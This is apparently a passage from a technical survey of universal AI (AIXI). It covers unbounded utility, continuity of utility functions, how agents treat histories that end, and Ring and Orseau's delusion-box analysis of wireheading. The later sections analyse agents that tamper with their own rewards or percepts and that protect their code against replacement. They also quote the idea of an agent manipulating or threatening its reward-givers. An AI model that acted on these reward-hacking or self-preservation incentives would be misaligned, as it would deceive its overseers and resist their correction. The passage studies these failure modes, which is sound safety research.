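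Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show how unbounded utility can cost an agent money. In their example, a St Petersburg gamble pays $2^n$ dollars if a coin first lands heads on toss $n$. Each possible $n$ contributes one dollar to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite. Lin, who values every dollar equally, holds a ticket for one such gamble. Someone across town offers to swap it for $100 and a ticket to another, identical gamble, and she pays $50 for the journey. On arrival she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still undecided and so worth more to her than any finite sum, which means she would refuse the swap whatever the other ticket had won, and she goes home $50 poorer.

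An alternative to bounding utility is to use infinite numbers. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, considers it premature to bound utility, because doing so changes how we value ordinary finite things. For instance, the value of an additional happy life would have to depend on how many others there are. He computes expected values with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones. If $\omega$ is the value of $1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$, the St Petersburg gamble is worth about $\log_2 \omega$, and a half chance of playing it is worth half as much.

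The method can therefore rank many infinite prospects, but its results depend on the order of summation. Ord adds the contributions of utility levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, most of which the gamble never yields. Adding one contribution per coin toss gives $\omega$ instead. For some sums with growing positive and negative terms, such as $1 - 2 + 3 - 4 + \dots$, even the sign depends on an arbitrary choice made in constructing the numbers.

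Russell and Isaacs have a more general objection to exotic values. The St Petersburg gamble is better than any finite amount, but it always pays a finite amount, so it must be worse than any guaranteed outcome that is better than all finite amounts. Its value would have to be above every finite value and below every infinite one, and no such value exists. If there were a guaranteed outcome worth half of $\log_2 \omega$, it would rank below the gamble under Ord's numbers, although it is better than anything the gamble can pay.

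John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice permit an unbounded utility function, but *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that some lotteries with infinitely many outcomes then have no defined expected value. *Utility need not be bounded* excludes those lotteries by revising Leonard Savage's axioms. An agent with a universal prior cannot exclude them. As a commenter on Christiano's post observes, its mixture already includes a program that draws a target at random with St Petersburg odds and then searches for an outcome whose utility is at least that high.

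### Changing the agent's beliefs

De Blanc also suggests considering fewer environments. If only finitely many remain and each has finite expected utility, every sum over them is finite. But limiting program length does not prevent the mugging, since a fairly short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3. Admitting only environments that run quickly does not help either, because a simple counter is enough to produce $n$ ones and then a zero, so the sum still diverges.

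Excluding the long runs themselves would make expected utility exist. But the agent would then be certain that no run exceeds, say, a million ones, and it could not revise that belief even after seeing a million and one. This restriction amounts to bounding utility through the agent's beliefs about the world.

A less drastic remedy keeps every environment but gives less weight to those with high utility. If we divide the weight of each environment in the run-of-ones example by its utility $n$, their total contribution to expected utility is at most the sum of the original weights, which is at most 1. De Blanc's theorem does not apply here because the new prior has no computable lower bound.

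The penalty, however, has to match the utility function. Yudkowsky considered penalising programs that need much time or memory. Dividing each program's weight by its running time would be about enough when a run of $n$ ones is worth $n$, but not when it is worth $2^n$. He called the idea a hack and asked whether such an agent should conclude that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since that takes less space to compute.

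A penalty matched to utility makes beliefs about facts depend on what the agent wants. Two agents with identical evidence would disagree about how long a run is likely to last if only one of them valued long runs. The penalty also causes problems when environments respond to actions. If an environment returns the agent's actions as percepts, the agent can produce a run of any length, so there is no largest utility to divide by.

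Yudkowsky later described another drawback in *Pascal's Muggle*. Suppose an agent gives a probability below $10^{-10^{100}}$ to a stranger's claim that he can save $10^{10^{100}}$ lives. Even if the stranger then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears in the sky, the agent should apparently still disbelieve him, because overcoming such a low prior would take more than $10^{100}$ bits of evidence, and nobody could receive that much.

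*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends priors of this kind. Under them, someone arguing for a gamble would have to give good reasons to believe that a huge effect has a small but not minuscule chance, and could no longer rely on the size of the effect alone. The post accepts that some long-shot gambles would remain attractive. A penalty that allows this much learning is more reasonable than one that no evidence can overcome, but expected utility still converges only if the probabilities fall fast enough as utility grows without bound.

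### Changing what utility depends on

The 2009 theorem requires that some program can guarantee arbitrarily high utilities, so it may not apply to an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc's example is an agent that values a percept sequence by its Kolmogorov complexity. This utility is unbounded, but no program can guarantee that a sequence has a complexity above some fixed limit. He states that every policy then has finite expected utility.

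That is true for computable policies under the sample prior in his paper, which gives program number $i$ a weight proportional to $2^{-i}$. A computable policy in environment $i$ produces percepts whose complexity is at most about $\log_2 i + 2\log_2\log_2 i$ plus a constant, and the sum of $2^{-i}\log_2 i$ is finite. The example fails with AIXI's weights. The environment that outputs $n$ ones and then zeros has weight about $2^{-K(n)}$ and utility about $K(n)$. The product is at least a constant times $1/(n \log n)$, and the sum of these terms diverges.

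Even where this escape works, it has little practical use. Nobody could ever confirm that the agent had achieved more than a certain fixed amount of utility, so a designer could not use utilities above that amount to reward or correct it.

De Blanc thinks his most questionable assumption is that utility depends on percepts. He compares an agent with such a utility function to a person who cares about perceiving family and friends but not about the family and friends themselves. If utility instead depends on the state of the world, as in agents that compute utility from a world model, his theorem no longer applies directly, and whether expected utility exists depends on the utility function.

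Expected utility still does not exist for one natural choice of utility function. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a draft note, considers an agent whose utility is proportional to the number of happy lives. It describes a program that stores all the agent's past observations, computes a huge number from a short input $m$, and then simulates that many happy lives. The program's length grows only with the number of digits in $m$, while the number of lives grows far faster, so the sum that defines expected utility diverges. These lives count towards the agent's utility even if it never perceives them.

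### Why standard AIXI is safe

AIXI has the prior that de Blanc's theorem requires, but bounded rewards and discounting keep its utility bounded. If each 1 in the run-of-ones example is a reward of 1 and the discount weights are $0.9, 0.9^2, 0.9^3, \dots$, even an endless run has a total utility of 9.

Discounting alone would not make the sum converge, because if an environment could give a reward of $n$ at the first step, the discount would only multiply the divergent sum by 0.9. Wyeth and Hutter's generalised AIXI allows any continuous utility function, and such a function is also bounded if the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts.

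## Assigning utility to whole histories, including those that end

AIXI maximises a sum of rewards, but the same way of planning works for many other goals. Wyeth and Hutter define a version of AIXI that accepts any continuous utility function $u$, which gives a number to every complete history $h$ of actions and percepts. The agent still uses the universal mixture $\xi$ as its belief, and it follows a policy that maximises

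$$V^{\pi}_{\xi,u} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\big[\,u(h)\,\big].$$

If $u$ is the discounted sum of rewards, the agent is standard AIXI, but $u$ can also be defined without any reward in the percepts. For example, utility could be $0.9^k$ if a lamp in front of the agent's camera first turns green at step $k$, and 0 if it never does. Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which explore because they value surprise, are also a special case.

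The computer scientist Richard Sutton has proposed that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Wyeth and Hutter point out that results supporting this idea typically assume that the next percept depends only on the environment's present state, an assumption AIXI's theory does not make. They also suggest that designers may prefer to specify the utility function themselves for safety reasons, since an agent that maximises an external reward would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose to give it.

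### Why utility has to be continuous

Some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose utility is $1 - 1/t$ if the agent first takes a certain action at step $t$, and 0 if it never does. Acting at step 2 gives a utility of 0.5, and acting at step 100 gives 0.99. Whichever step the agent chooses, acting one step later would give more utility, but never acting gives 0.

Alex Mennen's post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) uses nearly the same example to show what an agent might do in this situation. At each step, the agent picks the action that allows the highest utility. Acting now yields $1 - 1/t$, while waiting still allows utilities arbitrarily close to 1. The agent therefore waits at every step and ends up with 0.

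Continuity rules this out. Write $h_{1:n}$ for the first $n$ steps of an infinite history $h$. Utility is continuous if, for every $h$,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\; \inf_{h' \text{ begins with } h_{1:n}} u(h') \;=\; \lim_{n\to\infty}\; \sup_{h' \text{ begins with } h_{1:n}} u(h') \;=\; u(h).$$

The lowest and highest utilities still possible after $n$ steps must both approach $u(h)$ as $n$ grows, so a long enough beginning of the history nearly determines its utility. The waiting example fails this condition for the history in which the agent never acts, because even after a million steps of waiting, the final utility could still be 0 or almost 1.

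Discounting makes utility continuous in this example. If acting at step $t$ has utility $0.9^t(1 - 1/t)$, the utility of acting approaches 0 as $t$ grows, which matches the utility of never acting. The best time to act is then step 4, for a utility of about 0.49. Utility would also be continuous without discounting if never acting had utility 1, but then the best policy would be never to act.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that continuity is enough for an optimal policy to exist with discounted rewards, and Wyeth and Hutter rely on a similar argument. The proof starts with a sequence of policies whose values approach the highest achievable value. Because there are finitely many actions and percepts, infinitely many of these policies must agree on the first step. Infinitely many of those must also agree on the second step, and so on. Following the agreed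 behaviour at every step defines a limit policy. By continuity, policies that agree for a long time have nearly the same value, so the limit policy achieves the highest value. Continuity fails in the waiting example, where the values of the policies "act at step $t$" approach 1 but their limit, "never act", has value 0.

If the utility function is not continuous, Mennen suggests that the agent pick a tiny $\varepsilon$ at the start, choose a policy whose expected utility is within $\varepsilon$ of the upper limit, and follow it forever. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it could decide to act at step 101. It has to stick to that decision, because an agent that chose again at every step could postpone the action forever.

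The condition also excludes some goals that cause no trouble. Suppose utility is 1 if the agent ever presses a button and 0 otherwise. This utility function is discontinuous at the history without a press, but a best policy still exists, which is to press the button immediately.

### Continuous utility is bounded

With finitely many actions and percepts, every continuous utility function is bounded. Suppose one were unbounded. There are only finitely many possible first steps, so utility must be unbounded over the continuations of at least one of them. The same argument then gives a second step, a third, and so on. These steps form an infinite history $h$, and utility is unbounded over the continuations of every beginning of $h$. But continuity requires all continuations of a long enough beginning of $h$ to have utilities close to $u(h)$, which is a contradiction.

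Every policy therefore has a finite expected utility under every continuous utility function, so de Blanc's divergence theorem cannot apply to these functions. The theorem does apply to an agent that assigns utility $n$ to a run of $n$ ones followed by a zero, but that utility function is discontinuous. After $n$ ones the utility can still be any number from $n$ upwards, so no finite value for the endless run of ones would make the function continuous.

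De Blanc allows any natural number as a percept, so there are infinitely many possible percepts. If utility equals the first number the agent receives, it is continuous and unbounded, and its expected value diverges. He calls a utility function computable if a program that reads more and more of the percept sequence can produce upper and lower bounds that both approach the true utility. Every such function is continuous, so it is also bounded when the set of possible percepts is finite. In that case, his theorem can apply only to functions that are not computable in this sense, such as the one that counts ones.

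A designer could still send the agent arbitrarily large numbers one digit at a time, but longer numbers take more steps to arrive, and a continuous utility function cannot keep growing with them. Continuity thus avoids divergence by bounding utility, which has the drawbacks already described.

### Histories that stop

AIXI's mixture includes semimeasures, hypotheses that may stop producing percepts, so the probabilities it assigns to the next percept sum to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter convert each semimeasure into an ordinary probability distribution over both finite and infinite histories by treating the missing probability after a finite history as the probability that the history ends there. Calculating expected utility then requires a utility for every finite history.

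For utility to be continuous over finite histories as well as infinite ones, a history that ends very late must have nearly the same utility as the endless history it would have become. Apart from this requirement, the designer is free to choose the utilities of histories that end.

In a small example called the "perilous" environment, the agent has two actions, numbered 1 and 2, and each gives a reward equal to its number. Action 1 is safe, but action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the environment before the reward arrives. The discount weights are $\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac18, \dots$, which sum to 1, so always taking action 1 is worth exactly 1. The value of always taking action 2 depends on what one assumes about the histories that end.

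### Missing probability as death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. An agent dies at step $t$ if the environment sends no percept $e_t$. A policy chooses each action based on a history that ends in a percept, so without a new percept the agent cannot act again.

They also show that a reward-maximising agent treats death as a state with zero reward, even though the description of its environment never specifies that reward. For any environment that may stop, they construct a second one that never does. Where the original would stop, the second sends a special death percept with a reward of 0 and repeats it forever. These percepts add only zeros to the sum of rewards, so every policy has the same value in both environments.

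In the perilous environment, an agent that always takes action 2 receives its $t$-th reward only if it has survived $t$ times, which has probability $2^{-t}$. The policy is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2 \times 2^{-t} = \tfrac23,$$

which is less than 1, so the agent prefers the safe action.

This preference depends on the zero point of the reward scale. Suppose one action gives 0.4 at every step forever and another ends the environment at once. Staying alive is worth 0.4 and dying is worth 0, so the agent stays alive. If we subtract 1 from every reward, so that the scale runs from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, staying alive is worth −0.6 but dying is still worth 0, so the agent ends the environment at the first opportunity. If the environment had an explicit death state with reward 0, the shift would lower that reward to −1 as well, and the agent would still choose to live.

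Martin and colleagues prove two results for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever one is available. The first result covers only certain death, and a high enough reward can still justify a risk. If action 2 in the perilous environment gave a reward of 5 instead of 2, always taking it would have a value of 5/3.

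Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire. An agent that sought death would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Existing tripwire proposals require designers to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, and a very intelligent agent might find a way around it. This proposal needs no such condition. But they call it tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent is dangerous in itself, since designers would have to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

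### Why survivors expect to survive

An agent that does not know its environment has to estimate the risk of death from experience, which contains only steps it survived. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 100 to 1 that it is in the perilous environment rather than a harmless one, where action 2 always gives a reward of 2 and never ends the history. Suppose also that only action 2 is available for the first seven steps. The harmless environment assigns each percept a probability of 1 and the perilous one assigns it ½, so each step the agent survives halves the odds that it is in the perilous environment. After seven steps those odds are 100 to 128, and the agent gives the harmless environment a probability of 56%.

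When action 1 becomes available, the agent calculates that always taking action 2 is worth $0.44 \times \tfrac23 + 0.56 \times 2$, or about 1.4. It therefore continues with action 2. If it is in the perilous environment, it will probably die within a step or two. An agent that knew it was in that environment would have switched to action 1.

The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly. If the original odds were right, 56% of the agents that survived seven steps would be in the harmless environment. But an agent in the perilous environment can never learn from its own death, the one event that would correct its belief. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect.

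This effect is provably general. Applying Solomonoff's normalisation to any risky environment produces a safe version of it. The odds of the risky environment against the safe version never rise as long as the agent survives, and they fall whenever it survives a step that carried some risk. If the true environment is computable and AIXI keeps surviving in it, its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step approaches zero, however high the true chance is.

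This confidence, like the accuracy of AIXI's other predictions, extends only to the actions the agent takes. An agent that never jumps off a cliff becomes sure that it will survive its own course of action, but not that it would survive the jump.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. Programs that stop are in AIXI's belief only because no algorithm can filter them out. If such a program has predicted a thousand percepts correctly and then prints nothing more, one could conclude either that the world may be about to end or that the program makes no further predictions.

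On that second view, the missing probability could belong to any continuation. In the earlier sequence prediction example, the mixture gave 80% to another 0 after the symbols 0, 1 and left 20% unassigned. If the 20% stands for ignorance, the probability of a 0 could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, and the probability of a 1 anywhere from 0% to 20%. The agent's belief is then a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, containing every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

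The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory. A policy no longer has a single expected utility, because each distribution in the set gives its own value. To compare policies, the agent needs a rule for combining these values.

Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a utility function that is never negative, it is

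$$\oint u \, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\, db,$$

where $\nu(u \ge b)$ is the probability that the semimeasure $\nu$ gives to a utility of at least $b$. For an ordinary probability distribution, this is just the expected utility. For a semimeasure, the missing probability after a finite history counts towards level $b$ only if every continuation of that history has a utility of at least $b$. Each history that stops therefore gets the utility of its worst continuation, and the integral equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the credal set gives. An agent that maximises it chooses the policy with the best worst case.

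In standard AIXI, assuming the worst continuation gives exactly the same values as equating stopping with death. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, which adds nothing to the rewards already received.

The perilous environment is different because its lowest reward is 1. An agent that always takes action 2 has a probability of $2^{-t}$ of receiving a reward of 2 at step $t$. Otherwise the environment has already stopped, and the worst possible reward for that step is 1. The policy is worth

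$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\big[\,2 \times 2^{-t} + 1 \times (1 - 2^{-t})\,\big] = 1 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac43,$$

so the agent now prefers action 2. Its pessimism covers which percepts it will receive, but it takes for granted that it will receive some. It therefore counts on a reward of at least 1 at every step, which is all that the safe action offers.

The result depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible. If the lowest listed reward is $m$, always taking action 2 is worth $(2 + 2m)/3$, which exceeds 1 only when $m$ is above ½. Adding a reward of 0 to the list would lower the value back to ⅔, even though the perilous environment never sends that reward.

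However, the agent's choice no longer depends on the zero point of the reward scale. In the example where one action gives 0.4 forever and another ends the environment, subtracting 1 from every reward also lowers the worst continuation from 0 to −1. Staying is then worth −0.6 and ending the environment is worth −1, so the agent still stays.

### What a program can approximate

The Choquet integral also has a computational advantage. Wyeth and Hutter state that if the utility function is continuous, and both it and the agent's belief are lower semicomputable, a program can approximate the optimal value from below.

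The program uses the utility of a history's worst continuation as a lower estimate. As the history grows longer, fewer continuations remain, so the utility of the worst one can rise but never fall. The same is true of the program's probability estimates, so its estimate of a policy's value never falls. To approximate the optimal value, the program evaluates all policies in parallel and keeps the highest estimate found so far.

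If stopping means death, this can fail when some rewards are negative. Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 0. Whenever the program finds more probability for a further percept, it may have to add a negative reward, which lowers its estimate. A program can then approximate the value from above, but typically not from below.

Approximating values from below brings only a small practical gain. It does not improve Leike and Hutter's result that a nearly optimal AIXI is limit computable, because their proof needs only limit computable values. But it can help to prove that AIXI*tl* converges, depending on how strong a proof system the agent uses.

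Updating on evidence complicates this further, because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the past. The program can also approximate that probability only from below, so its estimate of the ratio can rise or fall as it runs. But the agent can skip the division, as in the AIXI equation, because dividing scales every policy's expected utility by the same positive factor and does not change which policy is best.

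### Whether to assume the worst

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, since an agent that does not know what comes next could equally use another rule. They mention looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability, following Solomonoff's normalisation. In the perilous environment, normalisation raises the probability of surviving action 2 from ½ to 1, so always taking that action is worth 2.

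The definition of value in Hutter's 2005 book is at the other extreme. Leike and Hutter describe it as conditioning on surviving forever. An agent that always takes action 2 eventually dies with probability 1, so none of its rewards count under this definition. The definition gives positive utility to some infinite histories but 0 to every finite one, however long, so it also violates continuity over finite and infinite histories.

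| Treatment of histories that stop | Value of always taking action 2 | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| Their rewards do not count (2005 definition) | 0 | 1 |
| Death, with zero reward afterwards | 2/3 | 1 |
| Ignorance, worst case, lowest possible reward 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Ignorance, worst case, lowest possible reward 1 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Normalisation | 2 | 2 |

The Choquet integral cannot represent every attitude to death, because when a history ends, the integral always assigns it the utility of its worst continuation. A designer who equates ending with death can instead assign that history a higher utility than every continuation, as for the suicidal agent, or a lower utility than any of them.

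In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the joint paper, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified the interpretation as death. He sees the computability results as one piece of evidence that pessimism may be a natural response to ignorance, but thinks the implications for rationality need further study. The paper is early work without complete proofs, and any application to safety would come much later. He also does not expect writing down a safe and useful utility function to be easy.

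## Agents that can rewrite their own percepts

Every utility function considered so far depends only on the agent's actions and percepts. An agent that controls what it perceives can therefore raise its utility without improving anything else. Suppose utility is higher the sooner a lamp appears green in the agent's camera. The agent can repair the lamp or hold a green filter over the lens, and the filter may be quicker.

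Eliezer Yudkowsky made an informal version of this argument in a 2005 mailing-list post. He expected AIXI to find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not rely on rewards to train it. Hutter had raised the possibility in 2003, writing that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, and that if there was nobody to manipulate, AIXI might hack into its own reward signal. He thought it would probably not do this, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive, comparing this to most people's avoidance of hard drugs.

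Ring and Orseau gave the problem a mathematical form in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They compare four agents and argue that three of them, including the one that seeks reward, would tamper with their own percepts. Researchers often call such behaviour wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

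### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, which is the world the designers care about, and a delusion box between that world and the agent. The agent's action also has two parts, $a_t = (d_t, b_t)$. The inner environment responds to $b_t$ with a percept $\tilde e_t$. The box runs the program $d_t$ on this percept, and the agent receives

$$e_t = d_t(\tilde e_t).$$

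At the start, the box runs a program that leaves every percept unchanged.

Suppose a cleaning robot's inner environment sends the observation "dirty floor" and a reward of 0.2. One program for the box replaces the reward and keeps the observation, so the robot receives "dirty floor" and a reward of 1. Another ignores its input and always returns "clean floor" and a reward of 1. Both programs give the maximum reward, but only the first preserves the robot's observation of the floor.

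The inner environment has no access to $d_t$, so people there could notice the tampering only through the rest of the agent's behaviour. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts, and it has to discover the box as it would any other feature of its environment. The box stands for any shortcut that gives a real agent control over its inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

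*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a variant without a separate channel for programming the box. The agent's action changes the state $s$ of the world, and the state determines a function $d_s$ that turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes. If the agent has altered its reward sensor to always report 1, $d_s$ returns 1 for every true reward. This is closer to how a physical robot would have to alter its sensors, through ordinary actions.

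Ring and Orseau's four agents all plan in the same way as AIXI, but with a prior $\rho$ that need not be AIXI's. They differ in their utility functions and in how much weight they give to future steps:

| Agent | Utility after history $h$ | Weight on future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | Equal for the next $m$ steps |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its percepts satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each step |
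| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the latest percept correctly, otherwise 0 | Equal for the next $m$ steps |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environments that fit $h$ | Only the step $m$ steps ahead counts |

### The reward-seeking agent

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to return a reward of 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on the probability $P$ it assigns to the box existing. Let $r$ be the average reward it expects without using the box.

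If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if it does not. Trying is therefore worth at least $P$. If the agent does not try, it gets $r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not, so not trying is worth at most $Pr + (1-P)$. The agent is certain to prefer the box when

$$P > Pr + 1 - P, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

An agent that gets no reward without the box will use it once $P$ exceeds 1/2. For $r = 0.5$ the threshold is 2/3, and for $r = 0.9$ it is 10/11, or about 91%. An agent that already receives a reward of nearly 1 per step has little to gain from tampering, so this argument applies only when $P$ is close to 1.

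Most agents would start earlier, because the calculation makes the least favourable assumptions about the box. It assumes that an agent without a box earns nothing by trying to use one and the maximum by not trying. Suppose instead that the agent earns 0.9 per step when not using a box, and loses only one step's reward if an attempt fails. With 100 steps left, not trying is worth 90. Trying is worth 100 if the box exists and $99 \times 0.9 = 89.1$ if it does not, so the agent tries as soon as $P$ exceeds about 8%. As in the earlier two-step example, the agent tests an uncertain action because it can use what it learns afterwards.

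The calculation holds for any prior that gives the agent a high enough $P$, whether or not that prior favors simple programs, as AIXI's does. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that it would also hold for an agent that replaced the mixture with the single most probable program. Better prediction therefore does not prevent the problem, and it could even help the agent find the box sooner.

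Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and Hibbard agrees that these fall short of complete proofs. In the reward-seeking case, they simply assume that the agent has explored enough to make $P$ as high as necessary. AIXI may not explore that much, and a dogmatic prior could keep it from ever touching its reward sensor. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a later paper on a safer agent, cites Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". Their argument supports this only for an AIXI that comes to believe in the box. (How an agent comes to believe that its reward is a signal it can control is the subject of the next section.)

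Agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments require no such assumption. If a working box is always within reach, the best possible value is 1 at every step. If the inner environment gives an average reward below 1, such an agent, Inq for example, must therefore end up using the box nearly all the time. It finds the box through the same exploration that keeps it from missing good actions.

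Ring and Orseau compare a reward-seeker with a box to a person on drugs, but note that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world, because it has to replace only the reward. This weakens Hutter's reason for expecting AIXI to resist. A person who takes hard drugs becomes less able to look after himself, but a robot that sets its reward to 1 and leaves its camera alone can still see an approaching truck and move out of the way.

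### The goal-seeking agent

The box can satisfy a goal-seeking agent's goal even though the agent has no reward signal to corrupt, because the goal is a condition on the agent's percepts. In the lamp example, suppose the agent needs ten steps to repair the lamp, while the box can show it a green lamp at the next step. If the weight halves at each step, using the box is worth at least $P \times 2^{-1}$, and repairing the lamp is worth at most $2^{-10}$. The agent therefore prefers the box when $P$ is above $2^{-9}$, or about 0.2%.

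In general, if the shortest series of percepts that satisfies the goal has length $k$ and the agent needs $l$ actions to achieve the goal honestly, it uses the box no later than when

$$P > 2^{\,k-l}.$$

If the honest method is as short as the fake one, the right-hand side is 1, and by this argument the agent has no reason to cheat. Its incentive to cheat grows as the real task gets harder.

The threshold in the lamp example is very low largely because the agent discounts later rewards so heavily. If each step counted 0.9 times as much as the one before, the threshold would be $0.9^9$, or about 39%. The agent would still cheat once it was confident enough, because the box saves it nine steps of work.

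Unlike the reward-seeker, this agent has to replace its observation of a red lamp with one of a green lamp, because its utility depends on the observation. It can then no longer see the lamp's real color. A designer could make utility depend on the agent's actions too, and assign zero utility to every history in which the agent reprogrammed the box. But the designer would have to know beforehand which actions reprogram it, and a physical agent might have countless ways to tamper with a camera.

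### The prediction-seeking agent

The prediction-seeking agent earns utility for each percept that it predicts correctly. Once it believes that it has a box, it can program the box to return the same percept forever and predict that percept every time, without studying the world closely.

Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will learn about the delusion box long before it understands the rest of its environment. When there are two possible percepts, the agent predicts the one with more weight behind it, so each error rules out at least half the remaining weight. It may therefore make about $\log_2(1/w)$ errors before identifying an environment of weight $w$, or about 1,000 errors if the weight is $2^{-1000}$. If all the environments with a box together have weight 1/16, about four errors might be enough to learn that the true environment is one of them.

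This estimate is rough. An error can rule out environments with a box as well as environments without one, so the share of belief in the box need not rise. Two environments can also look identical until the agent tries to use the box, so it has to try before its errors can provide any evidence about whether the box exists. But if it does discover the box, its best choice is to use it, because the inner environment can cause further errors, whereas a box that always returns 0 cannot.

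This agent also blinds itself. Its predictions are perfect because it has removed everything that was difficult to predict.

### The knowledge-seeking agent

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to minimize $\rho(h)$, which means ruling out as many possible environments as it can. It benefits from percepts it could not have predicted.

Suppose there are eight possible inner environments of equal weight, and each has a box and sends a different sequence of three bits. If the agent watches for three steps, it rules out seven of them and $\rho(h)$ falls from 1 to 1/8. If it programs the box to always return 000, all eight environments still fit its history and $\rho(h)$ stays at 1. Its utility, $-\rho(h)$, is −1/8 if it watches and −1 if it uses the box, so it doesn't use the box.

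More generally, if a program ignores the inner environment, the agent can learn from its output at most that the box exists, not which of the environments with a box it is in. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explains that an agent cannot give itself new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into the environment. He suspects, but is not sure, that knowledge-seeking is the only non-trivial utility function that an agent cannot fake this way.

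The formal statement covers only an agent that already knows which percepts will come but whose utility still measures, through $\rho$, how many environments those percepts rule out. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*. A learning agent might try it once to find out whether it exists. It could also use the box harmlessly, for example with a program that swaps every 0 and 1, which destroys no information.

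The argument also holds only if the box runs deterministic programs. If the box could produce random output, the knowledge-seeker could not predict it and would have a reason to use the box.

### When the environment can overwrite the agent

In this analysis, the agent risks nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau then consider a world that can damage it. The agent's code is now stored in the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is there. The agent can also propose changes to its code as part of its action. When it plans, it takes into account that its future actions will come from whatever program the environment returns. (Agents inside their environments raise further problems, which a later section covers.)

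For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent. It gets a utility of 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise, and it weights the next $m$ steps equally. They argue that under certain conditions the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the best survival agent.

The conditions are quite specific:

- The environment can leave the agent's code as it is or replace it with one particular program, the "simpleton". The simpleton always takes the same action and sets the box to return a reward of 0.
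- The agent can receive everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, as part of its observation, while the box changes the reward that counts.

The agent sets its reward to 1 as long as its code is intact, and the reward is 0 if the simpleton replaces it. The agent therefore gets the full reward exactly when it survives, so its utility is the same as the survival agent's, and the true reward no longer affects its choices.

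Suppose one job gives a true reward of 0.9 per step but carries a 1% risk at each step that the simpleton permanently replaces the agent. Another job is safe but gives no true reward. Over ten steps, an agent without a box expects about 8.5 from the risky job and 0 from the safe one, so it takes the risky job. An agent with a box can give itself a reward of 1 per step in either job. It expects 10 from the safe job and about 9.5 from the risky one, so it chooses the safe job, which its designers consider worthless.

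If the replacement program set the box to return 1 instead of 0, the reward would continue after the agent's own code was gone, and a reward-seeker would have no reason to protect itself. The drive to survive therefore depends on the extra assumption that losing control of the box means losing the reward. That assumption is plausible for many real agents, since somebody who shut down a tampering robot would probably also repair its reward channel.

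The second condition lets the agent watch for threats while it controls its reward. If it could only replace its whole percept, it would have to choose between full reward and information about danger.

The result also applies only to an agent that knows its environment. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable that a learning agent would come to act the same way, but do not prove it. A learning agent may misjudge the risk because it has no experience of being permanently replaced.

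The other two agents that use the box face a harder choice, because they have to blind themselves to use it. Ring and Orseau see two likely outcomes for the goal-seeking agent. It may first make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and then use the box for as long as it needs. Or it may achieve the goal without the box, particularly if doing so is not dangerous.

For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau assume a different simpleton, which passes on every percept unchanged. If this simpleton takes over, the percepts become hard to predict again and utility drops. The agent therefore has the same reason as the reward-seeker to protect its code. But it has to let in real percepts to detect danger, and these cause prediction errors. Ring and Orseau think it may well prefer the delusion box.

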